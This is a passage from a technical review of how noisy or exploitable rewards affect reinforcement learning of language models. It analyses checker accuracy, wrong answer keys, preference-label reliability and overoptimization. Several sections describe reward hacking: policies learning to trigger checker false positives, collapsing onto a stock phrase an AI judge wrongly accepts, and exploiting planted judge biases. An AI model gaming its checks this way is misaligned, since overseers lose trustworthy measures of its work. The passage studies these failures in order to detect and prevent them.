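According to this equation, a checker with any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. But the slowdown grows as the policy improves, because random errors keep σ large even when nearly every answer is correct. If 40% of individual rewards are flipped, going from 50% to 90% correct takes about six times as many steps as with clean rewards, and reaching 99% takes more than 13 times as many (own calculation).

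With a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy, because a weaker reward signal moves the policy less far from its starting point. Suppose a policy that starts at 50% correct would settle at 90% with clean rewards. With 40% of rewards flipped and the same penalty, it would settle at about 66% (own calculation).

To test the threshold, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems without a KL penalty and flipped the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs.

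| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicts. But the noisy runs were still behind when training ended after 1,410 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have caught up. The fall to 0.2% is also much larger than the equation predicts for a J so close to zero. The researchers suggest that overlong programs, which the training software cut off and scored as failures, may have lowered the real J further.

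At a J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones, and Rad and colleagues warn that false positives are especially dangerous. But their equation implies that accepting wrong answers slows learning more than rejecting correct ones only when the policy is right less than half the time, as it was here, and that the reverse holds when the policy is usually right (own calculation).

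### Preference labels on the same scale

If a checker flips each verdict at random with probability η, it accepts a share 1 − η of correct answers and η of wrong ones, so

J = 1 − 2η.

Random flips shrink preferences towards 50% by the same factor. If 17% to 28% of human preference labels are wrong, as estimated earlier, J is between 0.44 and 0.66, and the central estimate of 20% gives a J of 0.6 (own calculation). These values are well above the threshold.

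The comparison is rough, though, because J describes verdicts on single answers, while a preference label compares two. The policy also usually trains against a reward model that has pooled many labels, rather than the labels themselves. And the average J can be positive even when the signal is reversed on some prompts. If J is 0.9 on 80% of prompts and −0.6 on the rest, the average is 0.6, but the equation predicts that training will make the policy worse on a fifth of the prompts (own calculation).

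### Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for all answers to a random share of them. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% when 40% of the problems had reversed rewards. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0.

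With a J of 0.2, learning should have been about five times slower, but the model still improved quickly. Much of the improvement probably didn't depend on correct rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, without checking any answers, accuracy peaked at 70.21%. It later fell as the reasoning grew so long that the model ran out of space before answering.

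Gupta and Joshi describe an even more extreme result with a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test during its original training. When given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation on newly generated calculation problems and found that correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random or incorrect ones produced little or none. The 72.02% is therefore weak evidence that a policy can learn something new from rewards with a J of 0.2.

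Llama-3.1-8B did much worse in the experiments by Lv and colleagues. Its accuracy fell to zero when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. J was still 0.4, so a positive J was not enough to make training work. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability before training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well the model already suits the task.

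The harm also depends on whether errors affect whole groups of answers or individual ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is correct, reversing all the rewards leaves them equal, so GRPO learns nothing from the group, whereas reversing only one trains the policy to favour the other correct answers over it. The result for individual flips contrasts with the expectation of Lv and colleagues that they would do little harm.

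### Wrong answer keys

Unlike a random flip, a mistake in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the first 150 steps used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems (own calculation), so the policy had little chance to learn a wrong answer from repeated rewards.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested persistent mistakes by replacing correct answers with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. They started from a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong and found that about 16% of its answers were correct. After removing the correct answers, they trained the model on 12,769 problems for three passes.

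Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Averaged over five benchmarks, it was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The loss at 10% was therefore about 15% of the loss at 100% (own calculation). The researchers conclude that no level of noise is safe, but this doesn't mean that training on slightly noisy keys is worse than not training.

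Even when trained with every answer key wrong, the model did somewhat better on its first attempt than before training. It did about as well as, or worse than, a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Training had made it more consistent without teaching it to solve more problems.

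In the same study, Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used similar noise and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They replaced some correct answer keys with each model's most common wrong answers. Most models performed about as well with up to 30% wrong keys as with none, and Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70%. Llama models deteriorated when 50% or more of the keys were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles, which were probably rare in its original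 training data.

The studies conflict partly because they define tolerance differently. Zhu and Kang count any loss relative to clean training as a failure to tolerate error, while Rahman and colleagues emphasize that the policy still improves on its starting point. Some of the answer keys counted as wrong in the second study may also have been correct. If 16% of them were, as in the earlier dataset, a nominal error rate of 70% would be 59% (own calculation).

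Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the difference between models comes from what they learned before reinforcement learning. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong keys as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing answers. The researchers then gave a Llama base model extra training on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved this model even when 70% of the keys were wrong.

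### Can the policy produce the wrong answer?

A wrong key can reinforce a wrong answer only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared wrong keys that matched answers the policy was unlikely ever to give with keys taken from its own wrong answers during training. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics questions. The table gives the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after training. Its average before training was 24.8.

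| Wrong keys | Policy doesn't produce them | Policy produces them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

At a 90% error rate, the policy still improved if the wrong answer keys were answers it couldn't produce itself, but it ended up worse than it started if they were answers it could produce. At a 50% error rate, the policy's mathematics scores were nearly the same in both cases, but its average on three benchmarks outside mathematics was 57.2 in the first case and 49.1 in the second.

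J explains why only one of these policies ended below its starting score. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects correct answers and accepts a share s of wrong ones, so J is −s. If a share ρ of the keys are wrong, the average over all questions is

J = (1 − ρ) − ρ·s.

If the policy never gives the answers listed in the wrong keys, s is 0 and the average stays positive as long as some keys are correct. If it does give them and 90% of keys are wrong, the average turns negative once the key matches more than 11% of the policy's wrong answers. If only 50% of keys are wrong, the average cannot turn negative (own calculations).

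Averaging over questions makes sense here because learning on one question affects the others. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose almost as fast on questions with wrong answer keys as on questions with correct ones. Accuracy on the two groups diverged only later.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Programming tests often miss bugs, and a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training. One group of policies earned rewards for passing the original tests of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. The other group had to pass about 105 extra tests per task instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks and the number of steps.

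The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, the policies trained with them were 0.20 points less accurate than policies trained without them, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points more accurate to 0.74 points less. The misleading reward made training look more successful than it was, but had little effect on the policies' accuracy on new tasks.

The extra tests contain mistakes too, so some of the accepted programs were not really wrong. Zhang inspected them and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The policies didn't produce more of these programs as training continued, even when it ran for twice the original 400 steps. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so the policies apparently never found a general way to exploit the tests.

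These models had only 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, so a stronger policy might still find one. J was also high. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept about 15% of the programs that the extra tests reject, so J was about 0.85 if the original tests accept every correct program (own calculation).

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Suppose a checker accepts every correct response, but also any wrong response with a certain surface feature. If 1% of wrong responses have the feature at first, the false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. If the policy learns to include the feature in every response, the checker accepts everything and J falls to 0.

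Whether the policy moves in that direction depends on how much reward its other responses earn. Suppose ordinary responses are correct 60% of the time and responses with the feature are always wrong. If the checker always accepts responses with the feature, they earn 1 while ordinary ones average 0.6, so training favours the feature. If it accepts them only half the time, they average 0.5 and training moves away from the feature. On harder questions, where ordinary responses are correct only 40% of the time, that same 0.5 would be the higher average, so training would favour the feature (own calculations).

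Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues that follow this pattern. With one false positive of this kind, accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. With another, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the policy never exploited it. The loss of accuracy could be predicted from how often the policy initially produced the feature that triggered the false positive and how much extra reward that feature brought.

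The same thing happens with errors that nobody planted. In one case from the review, Zhao and colleagues used an AI judge as the checker, and 94% of the policy's outputs became a single stock phrase that the judge wrongly accepted. In another, by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed after the policy found a similar weakness.

This explanation resolves much of the conflict between studies. The policy cannot exploit random flips, and the leaky programming tests rewarded separate mistakes on separate tasks. Wrong answer keys are an intermediate case because the policy can memorize them one by one but cannot use what it memorized to earn rewards on a new question.

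Some results need another explanation. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random flips, which it could not have learned to trigger. El Mansouri and colleagues, also in the review, found that random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, and even random errors should lower final accuracy under those two conditions.

The explanation also risks becoming circular if researchers call an error exploitable only after a policy has exploited it. Egashira and colleagues avoid this because they can predict the damage from measurements taken at the start. For most real checkers, nobody knows the possible triggers in advance, and a short trial may not reveal them. In another experiment from the review, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, and never exploited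 the other two.

Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of which used a Qwen model. Qwen tolerates noise unusually well on mathematics, so typical results may be too optimistic for other models and tasks.

### What carries over to preference labels

The direction of the signal matters in the same way for preference labels, but wrong labels may do more harm than wrong answer keys. Most mathematics questions have many possible wrong answers, so a wrong key usually rewards none of the policy's responses. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, the policy's most common answer served as the key, and at the start only 37% of the keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. A preference label has only two options, so a wrong one always favours the worse response.

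Random flips are also a poor model of a reward model's mistakes, because a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes. A reward model's J can therefore fall as the policy trains, even if it was high on the starting policy's responses.

Lv and colleagues tested preference reward models by training Qwen2.5-7B against three of them, which agreed with held-out human labels 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. If their errors were symmetric, these accuracies would give J values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with the 85% model had a win rate 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the policy trained with the 75% model, a gap that could easily be chance (own calculation). Against the policy trained with the 65% model, the gap was 25 points. The least accurate reward model also gave less varied scores, so its lower accuracy may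 not be the only cause of the larger gap.

In another experiment from Gupta and Joshi's review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If errors were equally common on correct and wrong answers, 81% accuracy would mean a J of 0.62 (own calculation), about the same as a typical human preference label. Rad and colleagues' policies improved at half that value when the errors were random.

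## Does the signal stay reliable as the policy improves, and what restores it?

A preference signal usually becomes less reliable as the policy improves, even if the raters are as careful as before, because two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Adding raters can make up for this if their errors are random. Fresh labels help when the reward model wasn't trained on responses like the current ones, but neither more raters nor fresh labels will remove a bias that the raters share.

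### Why better responses make labels noisier

Test theorists call this effect restriction of range. Suppose the true differences in quality between pairs of responses have a variance of 3, and one rater's error has a variance of 1. The reliability is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Training then makes the policy more consistent and halves the standard deviation of the true differences. Their variance falls to 0.75 while the error variance stays at 1, so the reliability falls to 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. Under the normal model, the share of pairs on which two raters agree falls from 77% to 64%, and the share on which each rater picks the better response falls from 83% to 73% (own calculations).

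The two responses are now closer in quality, so each mistake does less harm than before, but each correct choice also gains less. The chosen response used to beat the rejected one by an average of 1.20 points and now beats it by 0.45. Halving the spread alone would have reduced the lead to 0.60, and the noisier labels account for the rest of the drop (own calculation).

Selection alone can lower reliability. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of every 16 responses, using a score with a reliability of 0.75 and normally distributed errors, a new rater whose reliability was 0.75 on ordinary responses will have a reliability of only 0.59 on the selected ones (own calculation).

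The effect is worse when raters share an error. In the earlier example, quality contributed 0.5 to the variance of a score, shared error 0.2 and random error 0.3. If the standard deviation of quality halves, its contribution falls to 0.125, below the shared error's 0.2. Even an unlimited number of raters would then choose the better response only 71% of the time, down from 82% (own calculation).

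### When listeners can no longer tell

In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) found that listeners agreed very little about modern synthetic speech. They randomly split the listeners who had judged each pair of clips into two halves. The halves preferred the same clip 81% of the time on BVCC, a dataset of older systems with audible defects, but only 53% of the time on four modern commercial systems. At 53% agreement, raising the reliability of the listeners' average vote to 0.8 would take roughly 300 listeners per pair (own calculation).

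In the same study, 76.4% of individual listeners agreed with the majority on commercial pairs that had a clear majority. Random guessing could produce a similar figure. If 15 listeners guessed on each pair and 11 matching votes counted as a clear majority, about 76% of the votes on pairs with a clear majority would match it (own calculation).

The two datasets had different listeners, and one used ratings while the other used forced choices, so better speech may not explain the whole drop from 81% to 53%. Automatic measures of speech quality also agreed with listeners less often on the commercial pairs. SCOREQ, for example, matched listeners on 90.9% of BVCC pairs but only 50.2% of commercial pairs, although such measures could still detect added noise almost every time.

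Asonitis and colleagues trained a modern speech model against eight different rewards. Training against SCOREQ raised the SCOREQ score almost to its maximum, but the model's Elo rating in a human listening test fell from 2,098 to 1,675. None of the eight rewards clearly improved the rating. The best, an equal mix of three measures, reached 2,125, which was within the margin of error of the original rating.

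### When wrong answers become convincing

AI judges that check answers can also become less reliable as the answers improve, though for a different reason. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and checked one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. J, the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, cannot exceed this rejection rate, so it was at most 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's (own calculation).

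The stronger model's wrong answers were harder to recognize. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. GPT-4o was a better checker than a 7-billion-parameter model, but its advantage shrank when the solutions came from stronger models, where a better checker was most needed.

This experiment compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that checkers with an answer key decline in the same way. Their review includes declines during training for other kinds of reward. A study by He and colleagues rewarded a policy for matching its own majority answer, and the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak AI judge to grade medical answers against a list of criteria.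 Of the criteria the judge newly counted as met, the share it counted wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. They found no such trend with a strong judge, so a decline is not inevitable.

### Accuracy among the best responses

Errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage, because optimization makes those responses more common. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this effect. The policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/β), where u is the response's rank under the reward model, from 0 to 1, and β is the strength of the penalty.

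Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly except that it reverses the order of the best 30%. As the KL penalty weakens, average quality rises to the 78th percentile of the starting policy's responses, at a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats from that policy, and then falls towards the 70th. If the reward model reverses the worst 30% instead, average quality at 1.2 nats is at the 89th percentile, almost the same as with a perfect ranking (own calculations from their formula).

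Zhang and colleagues tested whether rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria, remain accurate when comparing high-quality responses. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and its preferences also served as the standard for true quality. The rubrics picked the response GPT-4.1 preferred in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because ties counted as errors, and two good responses can easily meet the same criteria.

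GPT-4.1 then compared strong responses to the same prompt and added criteria to distinguish them. After four such comparisons, accuracy rose to 49.2% on the stronger model's pairs and 68.9% on the weaker model's. When the strong responses came from a more varied set of models, policies trained with the refined rubrics peaked later. On health questions, they won 34.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, up from 21.7% with the original rubrics. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, these win rates would not reveal any bias it has, but scores on HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-curated criteria, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

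### More raters per pair, or more pairs?

By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising reliability from 0.43 back to 0.75 takes four raters per pair. In general, halving the spread of true quality quadruples the number of raters needed to keep reliability the same. In the example with shared error, though, four raters raise squared validity only to 0.31, and no number of raters can raise it above 0.38, which is still below the 0.50 that a single rater had before the spread halved (own calculations).

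When training a reward model, it is usually better to use extra labels on new pairs than on relabeling old ones. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers a budget of 12,000 labels, which can cover 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. Suppose each label is right 80% of the time and errors are random. The majority of three labels is then right 90% of the time. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, the 12,000 single labels are worth about 4,300 perfect ones, while the 4,000 majority labels are worth about 2,500 (own calculation). Training on all three votes separately would avoid most of this loss, but the data would still cover only a third as many pairs. Adding pairs does have diminishing returns, since the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of their number.

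Whether better labels are worth a higher price can depend on the developer's budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumes that a weak label costs $0.10 and a good one $1. Averaged over five classification tasks, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture for budgets from $256 to just under $1,024, and only good labels above that. A small budget cannot buy enough good labels to train on, and with a large one, the weak labels' shared errors probably matter more.

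*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) seems to recommend the opposite. When labels are scarce, it advises putting more effort into each comparison by having a person first pick the best of N responses. When labels are easy to get, it advises collecting more comparisons. But its trade-off is between human effort and the resources needed to generate responses. It also underestimates the human effort, because it counts about log₂ N comparisons to find the best response in a tournament, which is the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds but seven comparisons (own calculation).

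*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that it was better to label pairs that the model scored similarly, and to spend more of the budget in early rounds. But the labels came from a simulated judge, and the study didn't account for how hard each pair would be for a person to judge. Human raters are close to guessing when two responses are nearly equal, so the advice to choose similarly scored pairs may not apply to them.

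### Raters who can check more

Better-informed raters can remove some of the errors that ordinary raters share. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of having people curate preference data. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good response to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. When people also followed a strict protocol that let them use search engines, run code and consult AI models, the gain was 3.2 points.

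The same people labeled a different subset of the data each time, and reward models trained on these subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. So the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is much too large to be. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. These results are benchmark scores and don't measure the quality of a trained policy.

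### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

Developers can collect labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to k rounds of this. If each round covers a distance of d/k, where d is the square root of the total KL, it gains

(d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)).

Adding up the k rounds gives

total gain = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

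Collecting fresh labels in each of k rounds therefore adds βd·log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single round peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.72. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 1.88, for a total of 3.24 (own calculation).

The formula assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same. The second assumption is doubtful because it implies that k rounds can raise the peak gain k-fold, however large k is (own calculation). If the spread of true quality halves, α should fall by at least half, since the gain from selection is proportional to that spread. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. They also note that repeated rounds don't reduce the loss from random error that α already includes.

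*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated relabeling over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but improvement slowed after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold scores turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, they stayed positive at that distance when each round restarted from the original policy.

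Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data. But using only the latest round's labels also improved considerably on the first round, so fresh labels helped even without a larger dataset. The experiment doesn't show whether human labels would stay as reliable over four rounds, because people have difficulty judging close pairs and a gold model does not.

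Fresh labels help little if raters can't tell the current responses apart. In the speech study, a combination of measures predicted 92.1% of new preferences when fitted to 1,000 labeled BVCC pairs, but 52.3% when fitted to 540 pairs from the commercial systems.

The table shows which kind of error each remedy addresses. Ensembles can also reveal some unfamiliar responses.

| Remedy | Random error | Shared error | Unfamiliar responses |
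|---|---|---|---|
| More raters per pair | Yes | No | No |
| More pairs, one rater each | Yes, if the reward model pools them | No | Only if the new pairs include such responses |
| Raters with more time and tools | Partly | Yes, if it comes from a lack of time or knowledge | No |
| Fresh labels on current outputs | Only by adding to the data | No | Yes |

### Finding the stopping point

No formula gives the stopping point in advance for a real system, but a developer can find it by measuring:

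1. Draw pairs of responses from the current optimized policy and have at least two people judge each pair. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about six points (own calculation). Check how often the reward model matches the same labels.
2. Set aside an independent measure of quality, such as judgments by better-informed experts, that plays no part in training or selection.
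3. Increase optimization in steps, for example by quadrupling n or adding a fixed number of nats, and save the policy each time. The steps can be fairly large if the peak is as broad as in the earlier experiments.
4. After each step, have the experts compare the new policy with the last one on new prompts. Continue if the new policy's lead is larger than its margin of error. Otherwise stop and keep the earlier policy.

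For tasks with known answers, Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward.

The number of comparisons needed in the last step depends on how reliable the experts are. If the new policy's response is truly better 60% of the time, perfect judges would need about 100 comparisons for the margin of error to be as small as the observed lead. Judges who are right 83% of the time would need about 220, and judges who are right 73% of the time about 470. Even with that many comparisons, each group would miss the improvement half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many (own calculations, assuming errors are equally common on all pairs). With too few comparisons, a developer will mistake a slow improvement for a peak and stop too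 early.

The procedure also can't rule out rare large errors that appear only at a higher n than the developer has tested. If the developer compares many saved policies and keeps the best-scoring one, part of its lead will be luck, so its final score should come from new comparisons.

The measurements from the first step help show what to fix. If people agree with each other less than they did on the starting policy's responses, more raters or harder prompts may help. If people still agree but the reward model no longer matches them, it needs fresh labels. If both kinds of agreement remain high but the experts see no further improvement, either the raters share an error that the experts don't, or the policy has little left to gain. After collecting new labels, the developer should restart from an earlier policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued from an overoptimized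 version mostly failed to recover, even with a retrained reward model.
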